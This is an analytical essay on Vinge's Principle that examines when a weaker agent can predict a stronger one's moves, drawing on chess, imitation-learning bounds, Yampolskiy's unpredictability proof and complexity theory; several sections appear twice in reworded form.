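# Does predicting a smarter agent's exact moves require matching its competence?

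## The argument and the conditions it depends on

According to Vinge's Principle, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complex for perfect play. Writers on advanced AI use the principle to describe what designers can and cannot know about a system more capable than themselves. The usual argument for it is that anyone who could foresee a stronger chess player's every move could play those moves, and would then be as strong as that player. This argument is valid only under conditions that it leaves out.

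### From a rejected story to a principle

The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls planning a story in 1962, as a high-school senior, about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. In the plot, scientists tried the device on a chimpanzee first. Vinge wrote the chimpanzee's story, *Bookworm, Run!* (1966), which John W. Campbell bought for the magazine *Analog*, and put off the one about the man. When he later tried something like it, Campbell rejected it, writing, according to Vinge's account in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

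Vinge concluded from this that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. He later applied the difficulty more broadly, writing in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), states the lesson as Vinge's Law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Arbital also lists ways around it. An author can plant the means of a solution in an earlier chapter, choose only puzzles that the hero can solve, or make a clever-sounding plan work. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Each of these gives the author an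 advantage the character lacks, usually time or control over the world, so the law depends on author and character working on equal terms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment, took the idea from fiction and applied it to chess. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) he imagined playing a smarter opponent. If he could predict exactly where the opponent would move, he could play at least as well by making the move he predicted the opponent would make in his place. By 2015 Vinge's name had entered technical research. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about successors smarter than itself.

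Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the general statement and its standard example, Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would play could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who want a superhuman chess program must therefore give up being able to foresee its exact moves "without machine aid".

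### Search, policy and playing strength

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. A program of this kind lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, forming a branching tree. It cannot follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a rough formula that weighs factors such as the pieces left on the board. It then works back up the tree, assuming that each side picks the branch best for itself, and plays the move with the highest resulting score.

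A policy is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities over moves, for every position. Any way of choosing moves yields a policy, whether it is Deep Blue's search or a grandmaster's judgement. Competence is how well an agent achieves a given goal in a given domain with given time and computing resources.

Chess players measure competence with Elo ratings, which are computed from game results. A player rated A can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) points per game against an opponent rated B, with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a 200-point rating lead gives about 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players whose results link them, directly or through common opponents, so ratings from separate pools of players can't be compared directly.

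### The argument in steps

1. Suppose that a weaker player can name, in every position that arises, the exact move a stronger player would make there.
2. The weaker player can then sit in the stronger player's chair and make those moves.
3. Whoever makes the same moves in the same positions gets the same results.
4. So the weaker player can get the stronger player's results, and is at least as competent.
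5. That contradicts the assumption that one player is weaker.
6. So a weaker player cannot name the stronger player's exact move in every position that arises.

Playing the same moves as a strong player gives the same results, which can be proved using notation from the theory of imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying an expert. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write J(π) for the value of a policy π, which is the total reward it earns on average over an episode. In chess, J(π) can be the average score per game against some fixed set of opponents. Suppose the strong player's policy is π* and the predictor plays its own forecasts. Both games begin from the same position. If they have matched up to some point, the forecast is the strong player's move, the opponent faces the same board and replies in the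 same way, and the next position matches as well. By induction, the whole game matches. (If the opponent randomises, each possible game is equally likely in both cases.) Playing the forecasts therefore has value J(π*), so the predictor has at least one way of playing as well as the strong player. It may also have a better one, which is why the conclusion is "at least as competent" rather than "equally competent".

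This proof does not assume that the strong player is perfect. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) likewise stresses that the expert's policy in its setting is arbitrary and need not be optimal. The predictor has to reproduce the expert's blunders along with its good moves. Yudkowsky noticed that this makes exact prediction harder than equal play, because he would have to model an opponent's limits and errors, which is a problem of psychology. Equal skill is not enough for this, since two grandmasters of equal strength surprise each other all the time.

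Foster and colleagues give the standard bound on how far an imitator falls short of an expert when its forecasts are nearly always right. If the imitator picks a different move from the expert with probability ε at each of H steps, and the total reward at stake is R, the shortfall is at most about R × H × ε. A chess game is worth one point, so with 40 moves and an error rate of one percent, the shortfall is at most 0.4 of a point per game. When every step carries its own reward, R grows with H and the bound becomes εH². Rajaraman and colleagues explain the square informally by noting that an imitator that makes one mistake may land in a situation it has never seen, stay lost, and miss all the remaining reward. If ε is zero, there is no shortfall, as in the original argument.

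The same inequality also shows how little the argument guarantees. Suppose Deep Blue beats every opponent in a set, and all of them beat the predictor. The gap is a full point per game, so the predictor must get at least one of Deep Blue's moves wrong in every game, but the argument doesn't require a second mistake. It allows for a club player who could predict 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves and miss only the one that mattered. The proof therefore puts almost no limit on how often weaker players predict a stronger player's moves, and the actual rate has to be measured.

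### Why people use the contrapositive

The argument says that anyone who can predict an agent's exact moves must be at least as competent as that agent. In this form it has little use, since hardly anyone claims to foresee a champion's every move. People usually know from results that one agent is stronger, so they run the argument backwards, from superior strength to unpredictability. For example, Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that, because of Vinge's Principle, superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies that humans cannot survey the options open to the AI. Yudkowsky (2016) concludes in *Vingean reflection* that an agent that builds a smarter agent, or rewrites its own code, has to approve the design without knowing the exact actions that will follow, just as Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing what it would play against Kasparov.

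According to the argument, an agent that can predict another's every move must be equally competent, provided certain conditions hold. The contrapositive is that a weaker agent either cannot predict every move or can do so only where one of those conditions fails.

- The predictor names every move that arises, and not just some of them. Yudkowsky, who calls himself a very weak player, could guess that Kasparov would sooner open by advancing the king's pawn than the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov would not allow a checkmate on the next move. He remained a very weak player.
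- The forecast arrives in time to play it. Someone who works through a chess program's code with pencil and paper gets the right move long after the clock has run out.
- The predictor works with its own resources. An amateur who runs a second copy of the program on a laptop can announce its moves, but take away the laptop and the amateur is an amateur again.
- Predictor and predicted agent have the same goal and the same options. A coach may know exactly where a tennis champion will serve and still be unable to hit the ball there. And a child who foresees every move of a parent trying to lose has learned how to lose.
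- The forecast is a single move and not a spread of probabilities. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, anyone can give each of them a probability of 1 in 37.
- The forecast does not change what it forecasts. A penalty taker who hears that the goalkeeper expects a shot to the left can shoot to the right.

When any of the first five conditions fails, a weaker agent may be able to forecast a stronger one's choices correctly. But if the forecast changes the agent's choice, even a much stronger predictor can be wrong, for reasons unrelated to the agent's competence.

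The condition about probabilities is less obvious than the rest, because a good set of probabilities looks like a kind of knowledge. Yudkowsky's guess of 1 in 37 for each move is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibrated means that events given a certain probability happen that often, and here exactly one of the 37 moves will occur. He also imagined a computer that picks its moves at random according to the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. On every turn, his forecast for this machine is identical to his forecast for Kasparov. Yet he would easily beat the machine and lose badly to Kasparov. The machine is weaker than Yudkowsky because he plays the best move he can see, while the machine plays that move only some of the time. Such probabilities express the forecaster's own ignorance and contain no more chess skill than the forecaster has.

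It would be different if the strong player really chose at random and the predictor knew the true odds in every position. Foster and colleagues allow for this by defining a policy as a function from situations to probabilities over actions. A predictor who drew moves from the true odds would reproduce the policy and score as well on average, without being able to name any move in advance.

The restriction to domains "too complex for perfect play" also ensures that a stronger agent can exist. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain rich, relative to a level of intelligence, if that level is not enough to make perfect decisions. Noughts and crosses is not rich for most adults. No opponent can be stronger than a person who knows the game, so the argument does not apply to it.

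The principle also doesn't work as a test of intelligence, because a weaker agent can be hard to predict, as can a player who chooses moves by rolling dice. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a weaker agent can be unpredictable if it searches among options that humans have trouble examining.

### Moves and outcomes

Outcomes are often easy to predict even when exact moves are not. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a local friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is quite sure where the car will end up. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named for the state of being unsure of a smarter agent's next action but fairly sure of its result. Confidence in the result comes from knowing what the agent wants and trusting its ability to get it.

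### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented the argument as a formal impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person can "accurately predict decisions of superintelligence". Then that person could also make those decisions, and would be "as smart as" the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. He repeated the proof unchanged in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

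The four-sentence proof leaves out most of the conditions it depends on. For example, it doesn't specify whether "accurately predict decisions" means all decisions, most of them, or the important ones, and only "all" produces the contradiction. Yampolskiy evidently means all, since his abstract has the words "precisely and consistently" and the subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* includes "Accurately Predicting All Actions". But the conclusion is then only that a person will get at least one decision wrong.

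The step from predicting a system's decisions to being able to make them requires further assumptions. A person might work out a decision a year late, or read it off a second copy of the system, which would ordinarily count as accurate prediction but would not make the person superintelligent. Or the decision might be to run ten thousand experiments at once, which a person could foresee but not carry out. Yampolskiy also leaves open what happens if the system learns of the prediction and acts differently.

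The step to "as smart as" also needs a condition. It holds in chess, because competence there just means results at chess. But a superintelligence is supposed to be smarter in general, and someone who matched its decisions in one narrow domain would not be as smart as it is overall. The contradiction follows only if the person matches it in every domain where it is superior. With all these conditions stated, the proof works, and it shows that no unaided person can name all of a superintelligence's decisions across those domains in time to act on them. I doubt that anyone has seriously denied this.

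## The argument and the conditions it depends on

Vinge's Principle is the claim that, in domains too complex for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The usual argument is that anyone who could foresee a stronger chess player's every move could play those moves, and would then be as strong as that player. Writers on advanced AI use the principle to describe what designers can and cannot know about a system more capable than themselves. The argument is valid only under certain unstated conditions.

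### From a rejected story to a principle

The name comes from Vernor Vinge, an American science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In 1962, as a high-school senior, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001) that scientists in the story first tried the device on a chimpanzee, and that his younger sister found everything but the chimpanzee dull. He put off the "important" story about the man and wrote the chimpanzee's instead. John W. Campbell bought it, as *Bookworm, Run!* (1966), for the magazine *Analog*. When Vinge later tried something like the human story, Campbell rejected it. According to Vinge's account, reproduced in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, Campbell wrote, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

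Vinge concluded from this that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them while they are children, in disguise or senile. He later described a wider version of the difficulty in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he wrote that writers who seriously tried to extrapolate technology had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), states the lesson as Vinge's Law, the claim that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Arbital also lists ways around it. An author can introduce what the hero will need for a solution in an earlier chapter, choose only puzzles that the hero can solve, or make a clever-sounding plan work. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took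 the author months. All of these give the author an advantage that the character lacks, usually time or control over the world, so the law depends on author and character working on equal terms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment, extended the idea from fiction to chess in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), where he imagined playing a smarter opponent. If he could predict exactly where the opponent would move, he could play at least as well by making the move he predicted the opponent would make in his place. By 2015, technical researchers were using Vinge's name. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about successors smarter than itself.

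Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the argument in general form and gives the standard example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who want a superhuman chess program must therefore give up their ability to foresee its exact moves "without machine aid".

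### Search, policy and playing strength

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. A search program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on down a branching tree. It cannot follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a rough formula based on such things as the pieces left on the board. It then works back up the tree, assuming that each side picks the branch best for itself, and plays the move with the best resulting score.

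A policy is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities over moves, for every position. Any way of choosing moves yields a policy, whether it is Deep Blue's search or a grandmaster's judgement. Competence is how well an agent achieves a given goal in a given domain with given time and computing resources.

In chess, Elo ratings measure competence from game results. Against an opponent rated B, a player rated A can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) points per game, with a draw counting half. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players linked by results, either directly or through common opponents, so ratings from separate pools of players can't be compared directly.

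### The argument in steps

1. Suppose that a weaker player can name, in every position that arises, the exact move a stronger player would make there.
2. The weaker player can then sit in the stronger player's chair and make those moves.
3. Whoever makes the same moves in the same positions gets the same results.
4. So the weaker player can get the stronger player's results, and is at least as competent.
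5. That contradicts the assumption that one player is weaker.
6. So a weaker player cannot name the stronger player's exact move in every position that arises.

A predictor that can forecast a strong player's exact moves can score as well as that player by playing its forecasts. The proof uses notation from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying an expert. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write J(π) for the value of a policy π, which is the average total reward it earns per episode. In chess, J(π) can be the average score per game against a fixed set of opponents. Let π* be the strong player's policy, and suppose the predictor plays its own forecasts. Both games start from the same position. If they have matched up to some point, the predictor makes the strong player's move and the opponent, facing the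 same board, replies in the same way, so the next position matches too. By induction, the whole game matches. (If the opponent randomises, the two games have the same probability distribution.) Playing the forecasts therefore has value J(π*). The predictor may also have a better policy available, so it is at least as competent as the strong player.

This proof doesn't assume that the strong player is perfect. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) stresses the same point about its own setting, where the expert's policy is arbitrary and need not be optimal. The predictor has to reproduce the expert's blunders along with its good moves. That makes exact prediction harder than equal play, and even two grandmasters of equal strength often surprise each other. Yudkowsky noticed this difficulty. To foresee an opponent's exact moves, he would have to model the opponent's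 limits and errors, which turns the task into psychology.

Foster and colleagues set out the standard bound on how far an imitator can fall short of an expert when its forecasts are nearly always right. If the imitator picks a different move from the expert with probability ε at each of H steps, and the total reward at stake is R, the shortfall is at most about R × H × ε. When ε is zero there is no shortfall, which is the original argument. A chess game has one point at stake, so with 40 moves and an error rate of one percent, the shortfall is at most 0.4 of a point per game. When every step carries its own reward, R grows with H and the bound becomes εH². Rajaraman and colleagues explain the square informally by the worst case, in which an imitator makes one mistake, never gets back on track, and forfeits all the remaining reward. For an expert who never randomises and follows one rule throughout,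 Foster and colleagues showed that a well-chosen training method needs a number of demonstrations that grows only in proportion to H.

The same inequality also shows how little the argument guarantees. If Deep Blue beats every opponent in a set, and all of them beat the predictor, the gap is a full point per game, so the predictor must get at least one of Deep Blue's moves wrong in every game. The argument doesn't require a second mistake. A club player who could name 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves, and missed only the one that mattered, would be consistent with it. The argument therefore puts almost no limit on how often weaker players can name a stronger player's moves, and the actual frequency has to be measured.

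### Why people use the contrapositive

In its direct form, the argument is that anyone who can predict an agent's exact moves must be at least as competent as that agent. This form has little use, since hardly anyone claims to foresee a champion's every move. People usually know from results that one agent is stronger than another, and they infer that the weaker one can't predict the stronger one's exact moves. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* cites Vinge's Principle for the claim that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies that humans cannot survey the options open to the AI. Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Vingean reflection* that it follows that an agent that builds another agent, or rewrites its own code, has to approve the design without knowing the exact actions that will follow, just as Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing what it would play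 against Kasparov.

The argument is that if one agent can predict another's every move exactly, and certain conditions hold, then the first must be as competent as the second. The contrapositive is that a less competent agent either cannot predict every move or can do so only where one of the conditions fails. The conditions are as follows.

- The predictor names every move that arises, and not just some of them. Yudkowsky, who calls himself a very weak player, could guess that Kasparov would sooner open by advancing the king's pawn than the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov would not allow a checkmate on the next move. He remained a very weak player.
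- The forecast arrives in time to play it. Someone who works through a chess program's code with pencil and paper gets the right move long after the clock has run out.
- The predictor works with its own resources. An amateur who runs a second copy of the program on a laptop can announce its moves, but take away the laptop and the amateur is an amateur again.
- Predictor and predicted agent have the same goal and the same options. A coach may know exactly where a tennis champion will serve and still be unable to hit the ball there. And a child who foresees every move of a parent trying to lose has learned how to lose.
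- The forecast is a single move and not a spread of probabilities. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, anyone can give each of them a probability of 1 in 37.
- The forecast does not change what it forecasts. A penalty taker who hears that the goalkeeper expects a shot to the left can shoot to the right.

For most of these conditions, a failure means that a weaker agent could correctly predict a stronger one. The exception is the condition that the forecast doesn't change the agent's choice. When it does, even a much stronger predictor can be wrong, for reasons unrelated to the agent's competence.

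The condition about probabilities is less obvious than the rest because a good set of probabilities looks like a kind of knowledge. Probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecast says they will. Yudkowsky's guess of 1 in 37 for each move is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the 37 moves will occur, but it is useless. He also imagined a computer that picks its moves at random according to the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. On every turn, his forecast for this machine is identical to his forecast for Kasparov. Yet Kasparov would crush him, but he would easily beat the machine, because he plays the best move he can see and the machine plays that move only some of the time. The probabilities express the forecaster's own ignorance and contain no more chess skill than the forecaster has.

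It would be different if the strong player chose at random and the predictor knew the true odds in every position. Foster and colleagues allow for this by defining a policy as a function from situations to probabilities over actions. A predictor who drew moves from the true odds would reproduce the policy and score as well on average as the strong player, but could not name the next move for certain.

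The restriction to domains "too complex for perfect play" also ensures that a stronger agent can exist. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain rich relative to a level of intelligence if that level is not enough for perfect decisions. Noughts and crosses is not rich for most adults. No opponent can be stronger than a person who plays it perfectly, so the argument does not apply there.

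The principle also doesn't work as a test of intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a weaker agent can be hard to predict if it happens to search among options that humans have trouble examining. A player who chooses moves by rolling dice is hard to predict too.

### Moves and outcomes

The outcome of a smarter agent's actions is often easy to predict even when its exact moves are not. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a local friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't guess a single turn, but he is quite sure where the car will end up. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named after this state of mind, in which someone is unsure of a smarter agent's next action but fairly sure of the result it will bring about. Confidence about the result comes from knowing what the agent wants and trusting its ability to get it.

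### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the argument as a formal impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person can "accurately predict decisions of superintelligence". Then the person could decide everything just as the system does, and would be "as smart as" it. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false. He repeated the proof unchanged in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

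The proof is a few sentences long and leaves out most of the conditions it depends on. For example, "accurately predict decisions" could mean predicting all decisions, most of them, or the important ones, and only "all" produces the contradiction. Yampolskiy evidently means "all", since his abstract includes the words "precisely and consistently" and the subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* refers to "Accurately Predicting All Actions". But then the conclusion is only that a person will mispredict at least one decision.

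The step from predicting a system's decisions to being able to make them requires further assumptions. A person might work out a decision a year late. They might read it off a second copy of the system, which would ordinarily count as accurate prediction but wouldn't make them superintelligent. Or they might foresee that the system will decide to run ten thousand experiments at once but lack the means to do the same. Yampolskiy also leaves open what happens if the system learns of the prediction and acts differently.

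In chess, the step from matching a player's moves to being "as smart as" that player is harmless, because competence there just means results at chess. A superintelligence is smarter in general, and someone who matched its decisions in one narrow domain would not be as smart as it is overall. To get the contradiction, the person has to match it in every domain. Once a reader adds all these conditions, the proof works, and it establishes that no unaided person can name, in time to act on them, all the decisions of a superintelligence across every domain in which it is superior. That is true, and few people would deny it. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008), an earlier paper with a related result, includes such assumptions in the theorem itself. Its result is that any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory for an observer with bounded capabilities, given that the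 entity has a finite lifetime and the environment is deterministic.

Yampolskiy accepts that unpredictability in his sense does not rule out statistical forecasts that beat chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. He also offers the rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise is proportionate to the gap in intelligence, but his proof establishes only one missed decision, which is not enough to support that proportion. He also cites Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, so it does not support a claim about relative intelligence.

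He concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This requires a further premise, that nobody can guarantee a system's safety without knowing each of its actions in advance. That premise is false for some guarantees. A programmer can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move without knowing which move it will play next.

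## Working out Deep Blue's moves by hand

A reader commenting on Arbital's statement of Vinge's Principle objects that anyone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out its computations on paper. Since a person can do whatever a computer can, only much more slowly, the reader finds it odd to call Deep Blue the better player and thinks the principle applies to such programs only under a time limit. Arbital's proviso "without machine aid" doesn't answer the objection, because pencil and paper hardly count as a machine.

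### How the 1997 machine chose a move

In its one-line description of Deep Blue, Arbital makes the common mistake of saying that it won the world championship from Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov that year but lost the match 4–2. It won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, but the world title was not at stake in either match.

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the 1997 machine, whose chess chips Hsu designed. It had 30 workstations, each controlling 16 chips. Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. In a twelve-ply search, one workstation searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 workstations then searched four plies further, which produced about a million positions, and the chips searched the last four plies. The software searched as deep as 40 plies along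 lines it classed as forcing.

A search that stops at a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange, counting a captured knight but missing the recapture. The chips therefore kept searching captures and some checks past that depth until the position was quiet before scoring it. A fast evaluation added up the largest and simplest terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. If that was inconclusive, a slow evaluation scanned the board file by file for king safety, pawn structure, pins, trapped pieces and many other features. At realistic depths, only about 15 percent of positions needed the slow evaluation.

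The team could adjust the weight of each feature in software, and did so between games of the 1997 match. A complete copy of the program made before the first game could therefore have been out of date by the second.

### A thousand years for one move

Hsu gives Deep Blue's sustained speed as 200 million positions a second, and the team's slides for Hot Chips, an engineering conference, list the same average. At that speed, the machine would examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, roughly the time allowed for a move. (Hsu's own figure is close to 40 billion.) A clerk who examined one position a second without sleeping would need about 1,140 years to find one move, and over 45,000 years for a game of 40 moves.

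One position a second is also far too fast for a human. Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer needs up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip does for one position. At one instruction a second, the clerk would need up to 11 hours for each position and about 46 million years for each move.

Alan Turing once played chess this way, with a much smaller program. He and David Champernowne wrote it in 1948, when no computer could run it, and in 1952 Turing executed it by hand in a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) gives his time per move as more than half an hour in one place and fifteen to twenty minutes in another. A modern computer needs less than five milliseconds per move.

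In 2004 the software company ChessBase built an engine from Turing's written rules. Its choices differed from the recorded game on ten of 29 moves. The programmers suspected a bug and consulted Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, who wrote his own version and got most of the same differences. One was on the first move, where Turing advanced the king's pawn two squares, scored the move at 4.2 points and noted that every other move scored lower. His rules give 4.4 points for advancing it one square, because that exposes the king less. ChessBase's programmer thinks that Turing, as a chess player, could see that the shorter advance was pointless and never calculated its score. Champernowne admitted that the two of them had probably been "a bit slapdash" with the arithmetic.

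If the reconstruction is right, Turing got about a third of the moves wrong while executing a program he had helped to write. Some of the errors came from using his own judgement to save work, and a person facing 36 billion positions would be tempted to do the same. Executing a program by hand predicts its moves exactly only if the person never takes a shortcut that the program doesn't take.

### Is the patient clerk as good a player?

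Suppose the clerk is immortal and never makes a mistake. There is a decent case that this clerk is Deep Blue's equal at chess, because the clerk eventually arrives at the same moves as the machine, and those moves get the same results. Following instructions doesn't count against the clerk, because Deep Blue also followed instructions.

The clerk matches the machine only if given 200 million times as long, and loses at any time limit that applies to both. If both get three minutes, the clerk can look at 180 positions. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so that is less than half of the 400 positions that can arise after one move by each side. If both get 1,140 years, the clerk plays as well as Deep Blue did in 1997, but Deep Blue can now look at 200 million times as many positions as it did then. At Hsu's rate of a thousandfold increase in positions for every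 four plies, it can search about eleven plies deeper.

The time limit can also change which of two players is stronger. According to Hsu, Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost to a PC program 1.5 to 4.5 in blitz and other shortened games, but beat it 1.5 to 0.5 in games that weren't shortened. Two games prove little, but the longer history supports the same conclusion. A computer first beat a grandmaster at blitz in 1977, and it took another eleven years for one to win a game at regulation speed. Because the better player can depend on the time limit, the definition of competence has to include time and computing resources.

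The reader is therefore right that the principle needs a time limit, but wrong that this makes Deep Blue's superiority doubtful.

Extra hardware works the same way as extra time. Hsu writes that IBM could have built a machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue by buying more processors, without improving the chips. If that machine ran Deep Blue's program, it could take under two seconds to compute the move Deep Blue would choose after three minutes. It would also be the stronger player, since it could use the rest of its three minutes to search deeper.

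The reader also suggests that intelligence might be a matter of efficiency instead of speed. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimates that Kasparov examined two positions a second, or 360 in three minutes, compared with Deep Blue's 36 billion. He lost the match by only one point, so per position examined he was by far the better player. But that efficiency would not have helped him predict Deep Blue's next move. The argument for Vinge's Principle compares agents only by their results, so anyone who defines intelligence as efficiency needs a different argument for the principle.

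### Whether there could be a shortcut

The figure of 1,140 years applies to one method. A cleverer method might reach the same moves with far less work, and Deep Blue's own search already used one such shortcut, alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program is evaluating a move that leaves its queen open to capture. Once it finds the capture and checks that it has no good answer, it can reject the move without examining the opponent's other replies. A search that skips such branches finds a move that is as good, by the program's own scoring, as the one a full search would find, and with a fixed rule for ties it picks the same move. Hsu estimates that, for a search of 40 billion positions, pruning reduces the work by a factor of up to 40 billion if the program tends to examine the best moves first.

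Anyone who assumed that predicting the unpruned program's moves required its full search would have overestimated the work by up to that factor. Nobody knows whether another large shortcut remains. Several results from the theory of computation leave that possibility open, although they seem to rule it out.

Computers can solve some problems with more time that they can't solve with less. This result is called the time hierarchy theorem, and it goes back to Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), *On the computational complexity of algorithms*. For example, some functions of an input of length n can be computed in about n² log² n steps but not in n² (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*).

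The proof uses diagonalization, a method that builds an object to differ from every entry in a list. Here the list is a numbered list of all possible programs, and the object is a new program, D. Given a program's number, D runs that program with the same number as input, up to a fixed step limit. If the program answers yes or no, D gives the opposite answer. If some program on the list could give all of D's answers within the limit, then on its own number it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no program can solve the problem within the limit. D does solve it, but needs somewhat more steps than the limit, because imitating another program takes extra steps.

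The theorem proves that hard problems exist, but not that choosing Deep Blue's moves is one of them. A program can be slow because it does unnecessary work. If it counts to 36 billion and then plays the first legal move on its list, a person can easily predict the move without counting. The theorem is also about how the work grows as inputs get longer, while a chessboard always has 64 squares. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any single result is one that simply prints it. Similarly, a table listing Deep Blue's move in every position would be faster than Deep Blue, although no one could build or store it.

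A companion result, the linear speed-up theorem, shows that a machine can cut its running time by almost any constant factor if it handles larger blocks of symbols at each step. Theorists therefore ignore constant factors when they sort problems by difficulty. But the clerk and Deep Blue differ only by a constant factor of 200 million, so this theory treats them as equally fast.

A more relevant result, from Zwirn and Delahaye, is that a universal machine (one that can run any program) cannot be sped up by more than a modest, logarithmic factor. No all-purpose predictor can therefore work out every program's output much faster than the program itself does, but this does not rule out a much faster predictor built only for Deep Blue.

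Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that computing a perfect strategy for chess on an n × n board takes time exponential in n. They left out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* notes that ordinary chess is a finite game and that the hardness result applies to the generalised version. The result describes how the time grows with n, so it sets no minimum on the work for an ordinary board, where n is fixed at 8.

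Fraenkel has also argued that the huge number of possible moves is not what makes chess hard. In nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps. Even a moderate-sized game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but a player can play it perfectly with a little arithmetic on the heap sizes. Given the result for larger boards, he thinks chess is rather unlikely to have such an easy strategy, which is a reasonable guess but not a proof.

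The 1981 theorem is about perfect play, and Deep Blue did not play perfectly. A program that plays on an n × n board with a plain twelve-ply search has fewer than (4n³)¹² lines to search, because a side has at most n² pieces, each with fewer than 4n moves, and so fewer than 4n³ moves in any position. That number is vast, but for large n it grows much more slowly than an exponential. The theorem therefore implies that the program must play some positions on large boards imperfectly, but it implies nothing about how hard the program's moves are to predict.

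In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome without going through almost as many steps as the process itself. This idea is closer to the reader's objection than the theorems are. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) observes that Wolfram's question still applies to one machine with one fixed input, although the usual classes of running time do not.

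Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Running one for n rows from a single black cell takes about n² updates. Some of these systems have shortcuts. Zwirn and Delahaye show that each row under Rule 158 is a simple repeating pattern, so a person can write out row n directly in about n steps. No one has found a similar shortcut for Rule 30, which produces a much more disorderly picture. On Wolfram Science, the book's website, Wolfram writes that he "strongly" suspects that complex-looking systems with shortcuts are very rare.

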